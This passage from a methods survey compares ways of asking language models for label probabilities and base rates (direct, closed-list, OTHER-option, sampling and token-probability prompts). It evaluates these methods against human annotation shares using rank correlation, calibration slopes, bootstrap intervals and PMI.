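The second term comes from disagreement between people, and no estimate can remove it. On an evenly split item, the perfect estimate of 0.5 still has a Brier score of 0.25. A model can therefore score worse on a more divided dataset even if its estimates are equally accurate. Comparing estimates with human shares leaves only the first term, the squared error, plus any noise in the shares.

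One can split the mean squared error by grouping pairs that received the same estimate:

mean squared error = calibration part − resolution + variance of the human shares

The calibration part, which statisticians usually call reliability, is the average squared gap between an estimate and the mean human share of the pairs given that estimate. Resolution is the variance of those mean shares, so it is high when pairs with different estimates also have different human shares.

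This split does not fully separate calibration from ranking, because resolution ignores direction. Suppose a model estimates 0.2 for every text that 80% of people would label positive, and 0.8 for every text that 20% would label positive, with equally many texts of each kind. The ranking is reversed, but resolution is at its maximum of 0.09 because the estimates separate the two kinds of text perfectly. The whole error of 0.36 counts as calibration error, even though no order-preserving rescaling could repair it. The split also requires binning the estimates when few of them are identical.

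**Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares two complete distributions over the labels of one text. Let P be the human distribution, Q the model's and A the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P / A) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / A)

where each sum covers all the labels. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose people split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Estimates of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 keep the order but are too extreme, and their divergence is 0.024 nats. Estimates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 put the wrong label first, but their divergence is slightly lower, at 0.023. The measure gives a good idea of how close a distribution is overall, but not of what is wrong with it.

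It also requires probabilities for every label that add up to 1. This suits ChaosNLI. On Words, it would require either estimates for thousands of possible responses or a single category for all unlisted responses. On GoEmotions, the human shares can add up to more than 1, so one would have to rescale them or treat each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Like Spearman correlation, it is unchanged by any strictly increasing rescaling of the estimates. It requires yes-or-no labels, so one must first choose a threshold for the human share. In the five-pair example, a threshold of 0.5 makes only pair A positive. Pair A has the highest estimate, so AUROC is 1 despite the two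 swaps among the other pairs. With a threshold of 0.35, pair B also becomes positive, and AUROC falls to 0.83.

AUROC therefore adds little to Spearman correlation for diagnosing errors when human shares are available. It is more useful when the decision has a threshold, such as when a researcher wants to find all texts that most people would call sad.

### Uncertainty in the difference between two methods

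On GoEmotions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached a rank correlation of 0.33 using the OTHER option and 0.23 using the direct prompt. Woodrow and Piech report a standard error of 0.04 for each. These standard errors alone are not enough to tell how certain the difference of 0.10 is.

Both prompts faced the same 500 pairs. If the sample happens to contain many comments with misleading votes, both correlations will tend to be lower, and part of this shared bad luck cancels out when one subtracts them. The standard error of the difference is

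√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2c × SE₁ × SE₂)

where c is the correlation between the two scores across repeated samples of pairs. If c were 0, the standard error would be 0.057 and the 95% interval would run from −0.01 to 0.21, so it would include zero. If c were 0.5, the standard error would be 0.04 and the interval would run from 0.02 to 0.18. The true value of c is probably positive, since both prompts use the same model, texts and votes, but one needs the estimates for individual pairs to calculate it.

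The paired bootstrap accounts for c automatically. Each repetition draws 500 pairs at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and computes the difference between the two methods' correlations on that sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an approximate 95% interval. Both methods must get the same sample each time, because separate samples would lose the benefit of pairing. The procedure works equally well for differences in slope, squared error or AUROC.

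If several pairs come from the same text, their errors are probably related, so one should draw whole texts with all their pairs. For base rates, the independent units are the labels. GoEmotions has 28, and a correlation based on 28 unrelated values has a standard error of about 0.19. Woodrow and Piech report standard errors of 0.12 to 0.20 for base rates on this dataset, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 on Words. An apparently large difference between two base-rate prompts on GoEmotions may therefore be quite uncertain.

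These intervals account for chance in the selection of pairs, texts or labels, but not for the effects of rewording a prompt or switching models. Measuring those effects requires running the comparison again.

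## Asking a model how likely a label is for a given text

A researcher who wants P(y|x) from a language model can ask it to state a number, count its answers over many runs, or read the probabilities it computes for each word. Woodrow and Piech compared three prompts that ask for stated numbers, along with a baseline that uses word probabilities. They found that the choice of prompt can double the score. On word association, Claude Sonnet 4 had a rank correlation of 0.21 when the prompt listed five possible responses, and 0.45 when the list also had a single entry covering all other responses.

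### What goes in and what comes out

In the table, the target is the label whose probability the researcher wants, and K is the number of labels on the list.

| Method | What the model receives | What comes out | The estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | The text and the target | One number | That number |
| Closed-set prompt | The text and K labels | K numbers that sum to 1 | The target's number |
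| List with OTHER | The text and K labels, described as a partial list | K + 1 numbers that sum to 1 | The target's number |
| Repeated sampling | The text and a request for one label, many times | One label per run | The share of runs that return the target |
| Token probabilities | The text, followed by the target | One probability for each piece of the target | The product of these probabilities |

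The direct prompt for ChaosNLI describes a study in which 100 raters each choose one label. It gives the two sentences and a target label, and asks for the probability that a randomly chosen rater selects that label. The model returns the number before a short note, so writing the note cannot improve the number. Each label needs its own call, and the probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction need not add up to 1.

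For the closed-set prompt, Woodrow and Piech put the target on a list with K − 1 other labels, which they draw at random according to the base rates. The GoEmotions version includes an instruction to treat the list as closed.

The OTHER prompt for Words describes the list as partial and reserves the extra entry for any response not on it. It also advises the model to give strong associates a high probability and weak ones a probability near zero. The closed-set example in the paper doesn't include this advice, so the extra entry may not be the only reason the two prompts score differently.

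A label's probability can be calculated from a language model's token probabilities, without asking the model to state a number. Tokens are words or parts of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token as it generates text. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, used these probabilities in GEM, a method for measuring how much one text, such as a peer review, reveals about another. To estimate P(y|x), the probability of y given x, GEM puts x in the prompt and multiplies the probabilities of y's tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, if a label's first token has a probability of 0.10 and its second has a probability of 0.80 given the first, the label's probability is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. The same calculation without x gives P(y). Woodrow and Piech used GEM, run with a 70-billion-parameter model,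 as their baseline.

### The ideal answer to a closed list

The closed-set prompt comes from contrastive learning, in which a model learns to pick an item's real partner from among random ones. Woodrow and Piech restate a 2018 derivation by van den Oord and colleagues that can be read as a guessing game. An organizer draws the real label for a text x from P(y|x), puts it at a random position in a list of K labels, and fills the other positions by drawing from the base rates. A player sees the text and the list and has to pick the real label.

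The probability of getting a particular list with the real answer in position i is

(1/K) × P(yᵢ|x) × (product of P(yⱼ) over all other positions)

Multiplying and dividing by P(yᵢ) extends the product to every position:

(1/K) × [P(yᵢ|x) / P(yᵢ)] × (product of P(yⱼ) over all positions)

Only the part in square brackets depends on i. By Bayes' rule, the ideal probability for position i is therefore

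[P(yᵢ|x) / P(yᵢ)] / Σⱼ [P(yⱼ|x) / P(yⱼ)]

Each ratio is the exponential of a PMI, so a perfect player ranks the labels on a list by PMI rather than P(y|x). Suppose 30% of raters would label a comment neutral and 10% would label it grief, and the base rates of these labels are 30% and 0.5%. The ratios are 1 and 20, so on a list of these two labels the perfect player gives grief a probability of 20/21, or about 0.95. Grief gets the higher probability even though raters choose neutral three times as often for this comment, because neutral would also appear often as filler.

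The prompt does not describe this game. It describes a rater who picks one label from a list and does not explain how the list came about. The literal answer to that question is

P(y|x) / Σ P(y′|x), where the sum covers the labels on the list

For the same comment, this gives 0.75 for neutral and 0.25 for grief, the opposite order. Real models seem to give something closer to the literal answer. When Woodrow and Piech subtracted the log of an estimated base rate from the log of the closed-set answer, the PMI rankings for Words and GoEmotions improved greatly. If the answers had already been divided by the base rate, this step would have divided by it again.

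There is no such distinction on ChaosNLI, because the list always contains all three labels. Its contents therefore provide no information about the real answer, and the ideal probability is P(y|x).

### How a closed list changes the order

The literal answer is too high whenever some people would give a label not on the list. If the listed labels cover a share c of the human answers, a perfect closed-set answer is P(y|x) / c. The table shows how this affects two labels for different texts.

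| | True probability | Share covered by the list | Closed-set answer | Answer with OTHER | Probability of OTHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label A, text 1 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Label B, text 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The closed list multiplies A by 3.3 and B by only 1.1, so A ends up above B. The PMI errors (−log c) are 1.20 nats for A and 0.11 nats for B.

Within one text, the list divides every label's probability by the same c, which changes the scale but not the order. But c varies across texts, and no order-preserving rescaling can turn 0.40 into 0.12 and 0.33 into 0.30. The same inflation is therefore a calibration error within each text and a ranking error across texts, and it can lower Woodrow and Piech's correlations, which pool different texts.

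The effect can be extreme on Words, where four random fillers are rarely common responses to the cue. Suppose 5% of people give the target response to one cue and 0.1% give any of the four fillers. A perfect closed-set answer is 0.98. If 60% give the target response to another cue and 2% give any of the fillers, the answer is 0.97. The second response has 12 times the human share of the first but ranks below it, because the ranking depends on how plausible the fillers are.

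### Why OTHER gives only an approximation

In the first version of their paper, Woodrow and Piech wrote that adding OTHER provably recovers P(y|x). In the revised version, they more accurately call the result an approximation.

The original proof starts from the guessing game, where each label has the weight P(y|x) / P(y). It then multiplies this weight by P(y), which cancels the base rate and leaves P(y|x), but this extra factor doesn't come from the game. The real answer in the game is also always on the list, so a perfect player would give OTHER a probability of zero.

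To get P(y|x), one has to ask instead for the probability that a random person would respond to the text with each of the K listed labels, or with something else. The right number for each listed label is then P(y|x) by definition, however the list was made. A model may still give a different number.

A model can also misestimate OTHER. Suppose it gives OTHER 0.40 for text 1 instead of the correct 0.70, but keeps the listed labels in proportion. Those labels then share 0.60 instead of 0.30, so A rises from 0.12 to 0.24. That error is large, but A is still below B, so even a poor estimate of OTHER can restore the order that the closed list reversed.

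Small errors in OTHER matter more when the listed labels cover few responses. If they cover 5% of responses, putting 0.90 on OTHER instead of the correct 0.95 doubles the estimate for every listed label. Many lists for Words probably have low coverage, because a single response and a few random fillers often account for a small share of what people say.

Checking how well a model uses OTHER doesn't require human votes. One can ask about the same text and target several times with different fillers. The target's estimated probability should stay the same, apart from variation between runs. If it falls whenever the fillers are plausible, the model is still partly treating the listed labels as the only options.

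### Results with short lists

The following rank correlations compare estimated and human conditional probabilities. The first three rows are for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Method | Words (K = 5) | GoEmotions (K = 5) | ChaosNLI (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List with OTHER | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Closed-set prompt | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Direct prompt | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| GEM (70B model) | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

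Including OTHER makes the largest difference on Words, which has by far the most possible labels. There, the closed-set prompt, with its short list, does worse than the direct prompt, which has no list. On ChaosNLI, the two list prompts have the same score because the list already includes every label.

Both list prompts beat the direct prompt on ChaosNLI by 0.08. Inflation cannot explain this, because neither list leaves out a label. The list prompts probably do better because they present all three labels together and require their probabilities to add up to 1. With the direct prompt, the model could give entailment 0.7, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0.3 in separate calls, for a total of 1.5, with no check on the sum.

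Direct questions can also produce extreme answers, even from recent models. When Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a statement about an everyday scene was to be true, their single estimates tended to cluster at the ends of the scale. Asking for five estimates with weights and averaging them reduced the share of extreme answers by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points across 15 configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Extreme answers produce ties, which hide any difference the model could otherwise have expressed. But Jhang had no human probabilities for comparison, so the less extreme estimates were not necessarily more accurate. In most configurations, the averaged estimates also moved less when the model received new evidence.

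GEM comes within 0.02 of the OTHER prompt on Words and GoEmotions but falls far behind it on ChaosNLI. This comparison changes the model as well as the method, so it does not show how Claude's own token probabilities would have performed. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people's first associations resemble words that often occur together in text, whereas "entailment" is a technical term that seldom follows a pair of ordinary sentences.

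### Results with longer lists

Woodrow and Piech also report results for both models with lists of 25 labels. The table adds the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. The slope is hard to interpret here because they do not say which variable the line predicts.

| Dataset and method | GPT-5.2, rank correlation | GPT-5.2, slope | Claude Sonnet 4, rank correlation | Claude Sonnet 4, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
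| Words, direct | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Words, closed set | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Words, OTHER | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| GoEmotions, direct | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| GoEmotions, closed set | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| GoEmotions, OTHER | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 1.63 |
| ChaosNLI, direct | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| ChaosNLI, closed set | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| ChaosNLI, OTHER | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

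The OTHER prompt gives the highest rank correlation in every case, except for a tie on GoEmotions with GPT-5.2. The slopes are less consistent. On Words, OTHER brings Claude's slope much closer to 1 than either alternative does, but GPT-5.2's best slope comes from the direct prompt. On GoEmotions, Claude's slope rises from 0.73 with the closed list to 1.63 with OTHER, although the rank correlation barely changes. A prompt that improves the ranking of the estimates can therefore fail to improve their scale, or make it worse.

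The advantage of OTHER over the closed list is smaller with 25 labels than with five. For Claude, it falls from 0.24 to 0.12 on Words and from 0.05 to 0.02 on GoEmotions. This drop would be expected if OTHER mainly corrects inflation. When lists cover between 30% and 90% of the human answers, a closed list multiplies probabilities by factors ranging from 1.1 to 3.3. When they cover between 90% and 100%, the factors range only from 1 to 1.11, so two pairs can swap places in the ranking only if their true probabilities are within about 11% of each other. On GoEmotions, a list of 25 leaves out only three labels.

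Coverage is a weaker explanation for Words, because 25 words are still a tiny part of a vocabulary of more than 10,000. There, the longer list probably helps the closed-set prompt by averaging out random differences between fillers. The combined probability of 24 fillers varies proportionally less from list to list than that of four, so it distorts the comparison between cues less.

The ChaosNLI results roughly show how much the scores depend on details other than the OTHER option. Their rows in this table are also headed K = 25, although only three labels exist. Claude scores 0.83 with OTHER and 0.76 with the closed set, but 0.80 with both in the results for K = 3. Woodrow and Piech do not explain the difference. Since a complete list cannot cause inflation, the gap of 0.07 must come from something else, such as wording or variation between runs. The advantage of 0.12 on Words is larger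 than this gap, but the 0.02 on GoEmotions is too small to attribute to the OTHER option.

### Counting repeated answers

Repeated sampling seems to imitate an annotation study most closely, since each run can stand in for one person. More runs reduce sampling noise, as more raters do, but the share of runs that give a label converges on the model's own distribution of answers, and those answers may vary much less than people's.

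Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, tested this on word association. They took 490 cues from a large English collection in which about 100 people had responded to each cue, and prompted three open-weight models 100 times per cue. People gave an average of 38.4 different first responses per cue. Mistral 7B gave 14.5, Llama 3.1 8B gave 6.8, and Qwen2.5 32B, the largest of the three, gave 1.4. For the cue BEACH, SAND made up 47% of people's responses, 49% of Mistral's, 31% of Llama's and all of Qwen's.

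Qwen's answers were good guesses at what people most often say. But if nearly every cue has a single response with a share of 1, the share is the same whether 90% of people give that response or 30% do. Less common responses all get a share of zero, where PMI is undefined.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, does not solve the problem. At a temperature of 2, Qwen still produced only 2.6 different responses per cue. Mistral produced 33.8, almost as many as people, but they were much less typical of human responses than those it produced at a temperature of 1.

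Stated distributions cover more options than repeated single answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the two methods on travel destinations, with 300 airports to choose from. Repeated requests for a single destination gave almost no variety, while one request for a full distribution returned 34 or 35 destinations. More variety does not necessarily mean more accuracy, so the comparison with human votes is more important.

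*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* made that comparison in 120 settings, which combined four model sizes, five labelling tasks, three ways of reasoning, and prompts with and without examples. The stated share was closer than the sampled share to the human share in 92.5% of the settings on randomly chosen texts, and in 98.3% on texts on which annotators strongly disagreed. Sampling was usually better at finding the majority label, and the stated share was better in only 28.3% of settings.

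This result is partly due to the sampling prompt, which asked ten times for the most likely human label. If a model knows that 60% of people would call a text hateful, the correct answer is "hateful" every time, so the sampled share is 100%. A fairer test would ask the model to answer as one randomly chosen person. Rodriguez and colleagues came closer to this by repeating the procedure that human participants follow, and their models' answers still varied too little.

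In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a comparison on nine behavioural-science tasks, stated distributions tended to be more accurate than sampled ones for general-purpose models, but models trained on behavioural data tended to do better with sampling. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second of all the models when sampled and last when it had to state the distribution.

### Reading token probabilities

Token probabilities give the distribution that repeated sampling would converge to, without the sampling noise. They therefore share the main weakness of repeated sampling, which is that the model may put most of the probability on one answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told a model the probability of heads and had it simulate a flip. The token probability for heads was often far from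 the value in the prompt, although the model could state that value correctly and could write a sequence of 30 flips with roughly the right proportion of heads.

They then compared the three methods on surveys about politics, culture and books, measuring the total variation distance from the human answers, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. GPT-4's stated distributions had an average distance of 0.229, its 30-answer sequences 0.278 and its raw token probabilities 0.550. The token probabilities were therefore less accurate than giving every answer the same probability, which would have had an average distance of 0.363.

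Much of GPT-4's error was in the scale of its probabilities. Temperature scaling raises all the probabilities for a question to the same power and makes them sum to 1 again, so it never changes the order of the answers. It reduced GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama 3 70B's only from 0.495 to 0.469. The models Meister and colleagues tested are now old, but the comparison shows that a poor score for token probabilities can come from ranking errors or calibration errors, depending on the model.

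Labels that can apply together pose a further difficulty. Their probabilities can add up to more than 1, but next-token probabilities must sum to 1, as must those of the answers to a closed-set prompt. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models list all the labels that fit a text. At each step, the models gave nearly all the probability to one label and almost none to the rest, including labels they listed next. Larger models concentrated the probability even more.

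Larger models also ordered the labels more consistently. On a version of GoEmotions with seven groups of emotions, the label ranked second at the first step was the next one listed in 57.9% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and 77.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. This suggests that size can make ranking more consistent while making the scale of the probabilities worse. It doesn't show that larger models rank emotions more as people do, because it compares a model's ranking with its own next answer rather than with the annotators' labels.

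Ma and colleagues compared several ways of turning these probabilities into estimates of the human shares. With the 70-billion-parameter model, comparing each label's score at the first step with the score for "none" gave a total absolute error of 4.71 across the seven emotions. Asking about one emotion at a time, and using the probability that the model would call it reasonable, reduced the error to 1.32. This removed the competition between labels, but the estimates were no closer to the human shares than those from giving every listed label a probability near 1 and every other label one near 0, which had an error of 1.31.

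*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) found that token probabilities did better than models' prompted answers on questions about language. The paper studied what models have learned about which strings of words are likely, and token probabilities are the natural measure of that. A label probability is a fact about people, and a model can describe people's behaviour without being likely to behave that way itself. Word association involves both likely strings of words and people's behaviour, which fits GEM's relatively good score there.

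Many commercial services reveal the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, and *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* estimates that a full distribution over 300 airports takes 300 to 900 passes through the model. One label can also begin with different tokens, such as "happy" and "Happy", so researchers have to decide how to combine their probabilities. GEM avoids closed-set inflation because it does not force all probability onto a list, but it can underestimate a label when the model gives more probability to another wording for the same thing.

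### Reasoning before the estimate

Woodrow and Piech's prompts ask only for a formatted answer, so the model can't discuss the text first unless it reasons internally. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tested two kinds of reasoning with stated probabilities in 50 settings. Telling conventional models to think step by step brought their estimates closer to the human shares in 72% of settings on random texts and 70% on texts with strong disagreement. When the task was to judge which chatbot response is more helpful, the average error on cases with strong disagreement fell from 0.272 to 0.202.

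Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which were trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, did not show the same benefit. On texts with strong disagreement, they beat their conventional counterparts in only 18% of settings, and longer reasoning rarely helped. On random texts, the results were mixed. These scores measure the absolute gap between estimated and human shares, so we cannot tell from them whether reasoning changed the order of the estimates or only their scale.

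A manual check of 40 texts on which a reasoning model and a conventional model disagreed suggests a possible cause. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the annotation guidelines and treated all raters as applying them the same way, while the conventional model's response covered how people with different backgrounds might react.

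## Asking a model how common a label is overall

A base-rate question contains a label but no text, so the model must know or guess how often people gave that label across a dataset. Woodrow and Piech got better estimates by adding a few examples from the dataset to the question. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rank correlation between estimated and true base rates rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on Words and from 0.44 to 0.74 on GoEmotions. The gain on GoEmotions is much less certain because that dataset has only 28 labels.

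### Why general knowledge is not enough

How common a word is in English does not determine how often people give it as an association. "The" and "of" are among the most common words, but few cues bring them to mind. Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026), in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, list the ten most frequent responses in a large English collection, added up over all cues: money, food, water, car, music, green, red, love, work and old. In their German collection, which follows the same design, music ranks second instead of fifth, and school, which is missing from the English top ten, ranks fourth.

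General frequency is still a partial guide. Nelson and McEvoy (2000), in *What is this thing called frequency?*, found that common words have more connections from other words, so more cues lead to them. A model that ranked responses by general frequency would therefore get some of the order right but put words like "the" far too high.

A model might also judge base rates from its own associations, which may lean towards common words. Rodriguez and colleagues compared how often each response and its cue appear in Wikipedia. On average (geometric mean), people's responses were exactly as frequent as the cues, while Mistral 7B's were 1.6 times as frequent, Llama 3.1 8B's 2.6 times and Qwen2.5 32B's 4.7 times. Part of this difference may come from counting each distinct cue–response pair once, because people's many unusual responses then pull their average down, while Qwen gave hardly any. Rodriguez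 and colleagues did not ask the models for base rates, so this is only a possible source of error.

General knowledge does not settle the base rates of GoEmotions and ChaosNLI either, because they also depend on how researchers selected the texts.

### The open and the grounded prompt

The open prompt for Words is a single sentence plus instructions for formatting the answer. It asks for the probability that the target word is the first response to a random cue in a free-association task.

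The grounded prompt describes a large study and defines the base rate as an average over all possible cues. It lists some response words from the dataset without their frequencies, and a few cues with their common responses. Finally, it gives typical base rates of 0.001 to 0.01 for very common responses such as WATER and LOVE, 0.00001 to 0.0001 for most words, and as little as 0.000001 for rare ones.

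The model can learn the scale of the base rates from these ranges, but not from the examples alone. The ranges fit the size of the dataset well. With 10,469 possible responses, the average base rate is about 0.0001, and a single response from one participant to one cue would amount to about 0.0000013. But the ranges don't cover values between 0.0001 and 0.001, such as the base rate of PUSH, which is 0.0005.

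For ranking by PMI, it helps to know the spread of the base rates but not their overall level, because the spread determines how far a rare label rises above a common one.

The grounded prompt uses material from the target dataset, so the method needs a little data and is not strictly zero-shot, as Woodrow and Piech acknowledge. The prompt also differs from the open prompt in its description, examples and ranges, so comparing the two cannot show which of these helped. Woodrow and Piech print the base-rate prompts for Words but not for GoEmotions, so it is unclear whether the GoEmotions version also states ranges.

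### How accurate the estimated base rates are

| Dataset and prompt | GPT-5.2, rank correlation | GPT-5.2, slope | Claude Sonnet 4, rank correlation | Claude Sonnet 4, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, open | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Words, grounded | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GoEmotions, open | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| GoEmotions, grounded | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

On Words, the standard errors of the rank correlations are 0.02 to 0.03, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. GPT-5.2 gains more than Claude and overtakes it, although Claude ranked the conditional probabilities better.

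The slopes on Words stay well below 1 despite the stated ranges, and Claude's falls slightly. A slope can be low even when the estimates have the right spread, because it is the correlation multiplied by a ratio of spreads. For Claude's open prompt, the slope and the rank correlation are both 0.63. If the rank correlation is close to the Pearson correlation, the estimates are about as spread out as the true base rates, whichever variable the line predicts, and the low slope comes entirely from the weak correlation between them.

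On GoEmotions, grounding brings both models' slopes close to 1 and raises both rank correlations by about 0.3. Claude's two correlations have standard errors of 0.19 and 0.12. The 95% interval for its gain would run from −0.14 to 0.74 if their errors were unrelated, and from −0.03 to 0.63 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. GPT-5.2's similar gain adds little evidence because it was measured on the same 28 labels. Grounding probably helps on GoEmotions, but the results do not show by how much.

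### Counting votes or averaging estimates instead

A researcher who can collect some human votes may not need to ask a model for base rates. With n random votes, the relative standard error of a counted base rate p is √((1 − p) / (np)). For sadness, which has a base rate of 0.033 in GoEmotions, 500 votes give a relative error of about 24%, or 0.24 nats of PMI. For PUSH, 500 votes would most likely contain no occurrences, and the same precision would take about 34,000 votes. Counting can therefore realistically replace the prompt when there are 28 labels, but not when there are 10,000.

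A model's estimate can also supplement a small count. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for 178 population statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with a certain combination of health conditions. Most of the models tested, which have since been superseded, were on average no more accurate than an estimate based on five random observations. But combining the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini with five observations gave a better estimate than the observations alone in about 70% of cases.

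To combine the two for a base rate, one can treat the model's estimate m as if it were worth k votes:

combined base rate = (k × m + number of votes for the label) / (k + n)

Suppose a model estimates a base rate of 0.10 for sadness, the researcher gives this estimate the weight of five votes, and four of 100 actual votes are for sadness. The combined estimate is (0.5 + 4) / 105, or 0.043. The right number of votes for base rates may differ from five, since Renda and colleagues mostly asked about averages such as salaries and weights. Five votes provide little information about a rare label, because 85% of the time they would include none for sadness.

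Another option requires texts but no votes. A base rate is the average of the conditional probabilities over the texts in a dataset, so a researcher can estimate P(y|x) for many texts and average the results. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, calculated such averages for models that return probabilities over a list of options, and measured the total variation distance between these averages and the true label frequencies. On a dataset of user requests, the distance was at most 0.033 for every model used without training on the task. It was 0.17 to 0.38 on financial sentiment and 0.23 to 0.27 on hate speech, where the models favored some labels over others.

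The good result on user requests may be partly due to the set-up, because each list contained only a few of the 150 possible labels, always including the correct one. In general, averaging removes errors that vary from text to text, but not a tendency to overestimate the same label in every text.

For PMI, however, such a tendency can cancel out. If a model multiplies the conditional probability of anger by the same factor c on every text, the average is also too high by a factor of c, and

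log(c × P(y|x)) − log(c × P(y)) = log P(y|x) − log P(y)

A separately elicited base rate doesn't offer this protection. Woodrow and Piech did not test averaging. On Words, it would take a lot of work because it requires an estimate for every response over a large sample of cues.

### How much PMI depends on the base rate

An error in the base rate matters only if base rates contribute much to the differences in PMI between pairs. Woodrow and Piech compare the two contributions with a variance ratio, which we can call R:

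R = Var(log P(y)) / Var(log P(y|x))

Both variances come from the human data for the pairs in the test. When R is well above 1, the base rates vary more than the conditional probabilities. The last column of the table shows the rank correlation with true PMI obtained by ignoring the texts and ranking the pairs by true base rate, rarest label first.

| Dataset | Variance of log conditional probability | Variance of log base rate | R | Correlation of true base rate alone with PMI |
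|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.867 | 3.349 | 3.86 | 0.86 |
| GoEmotions | 0.285 | 0.768 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
| ChaosNLI | 2.123 | 0.144 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

R leaves out the covariance of the two terms, which also affects PMI:

Var(PMI) = Var(log P(y|x)) + Var(log P(y)) − 2 Cov(log P(y|x), log P(y))

If the covariance were zero, the base rate alone would have a Pearson correlation of √(R / (1 + R)) with PMI, which is 0.89 on Words, 0.85 on GoEmotions and 0.25 on ChaosNLI. The observed rank correlations are lower on all three, which suggests that labels with high base rates also tend to get larger shares on individual texts. On ChaosNLI, this appears to cancel the effect of the base rate completely. With only three labels, a label is common overall because it gets large shares on many texts, so subtracting its base rate doesn't systematically disadvantage it.

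R also depends on which pairs the test includes and how many people voted. Perhaps half of the variance in the GoEmotions log shares is sampling noise, and without it R would be above 5. Including emotions that almost nobody chose for a comment would lower R, because it would widen the range of conditional probabilities.

### PMI scores with estimated base rates

The simplest way to get PMI is to define it in the prompt and ask for a single number. With Claude, this gave rank correlations of 0.48 on Words, 0.34 on GoEmotions and 0.72 on ChaosNLI. Asking separately for the conditional probability (with the direct prompt) and the base rate (with the open prompt) raised the correlations to 0.63, 0.40 and 0.75.

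Including a base rate helps most where R is high. With lists of 25 labels, the closed-set prompt's answers alone correlated with PMI at only 0.33 on Words and 0.18 on GoEmotions. Subtracting the log of the openly elicited base rate raised these correlations to 0.64 and 0.45, but left the correlation on ChaosNLI at 0.73.

Combining the OTHER prompt with the grounded base-rate prompt worked best. With lists of five labels, the combination reached 0.70 on Words and 0.57 on GoEmotions. With lists of 25, Claude scored 0.69 on Words and GPT-5.2 scored 0.74, which is consistent with GPT-5.2 ranking the base rates better.

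### Replacing the estimated base rates with the true ones

Woodrow and Piech measured the effect of the base-rate errors by keeping each conditional estimate and replacing the estimated base rate with the true one. The table shows Claude's rank correlations with PMI before and after the replacement.

| Source of the conditional estimate | Words, estimated base rate | Words, true base rate | GoEmotions, estimated base rate | GoEmotions, true base rate |
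|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Closed set, 25 labels | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| OTHER, 5 labels | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| OTHER, 25 labels | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| None | – | 0.86 | – | 0.77 |

The replacement raises every score on Words and GoEmotions. It makes essentially no difference to the OTHER method on ChaosNLI, as expected given the low R. In the first version of their paper, Woodrow and Piech concluded that where R is high, base-rate errors cause most of the gap between current and achievable scores.

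The last row complicates that conclusion. On Words, the true base rate alone scores 0.86, and adding the conditional estimates from the OTHER prompt with five labels raises the score by only 0.02. On GoEmotions, adding them lowers the score from 0.77 to 0.65, so a researcher who knew the true base rates would rank the pairs better by using those rates alone.

The scores after replacement are high partly because the true log base rate is now a term in both the estimated PMI and the true PMI, so the two would correlate even if the conditional estimates were meaningless. If random numbers with the same spread as the true log shares replaced the conditional estimates, the expected correlation would be the score for the base rate alone multiplied by √(R / (1 + R)), which is about 0.76 on Words and 0.66 on GoEmotions. Claude's conditional estimates clearly beat that on Words, but none of them does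 on GoEmotions.

Claude's conditional estimates for GoEmotions contain some information, since their rank correlation with the human shares is positive. They can still make the PMI ranking worse if their logarithms are much too spread out, because their errors then outweigh the differences in base rates. A tendency to give common emotions too much probability would also make it worse. Even ideally scaled estimates could add little. If they are unrelated to the base rates, the variances imply a gain of only 0.01 to 0.02 over the base rate alone.

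### Longer lists and lower PMI scores

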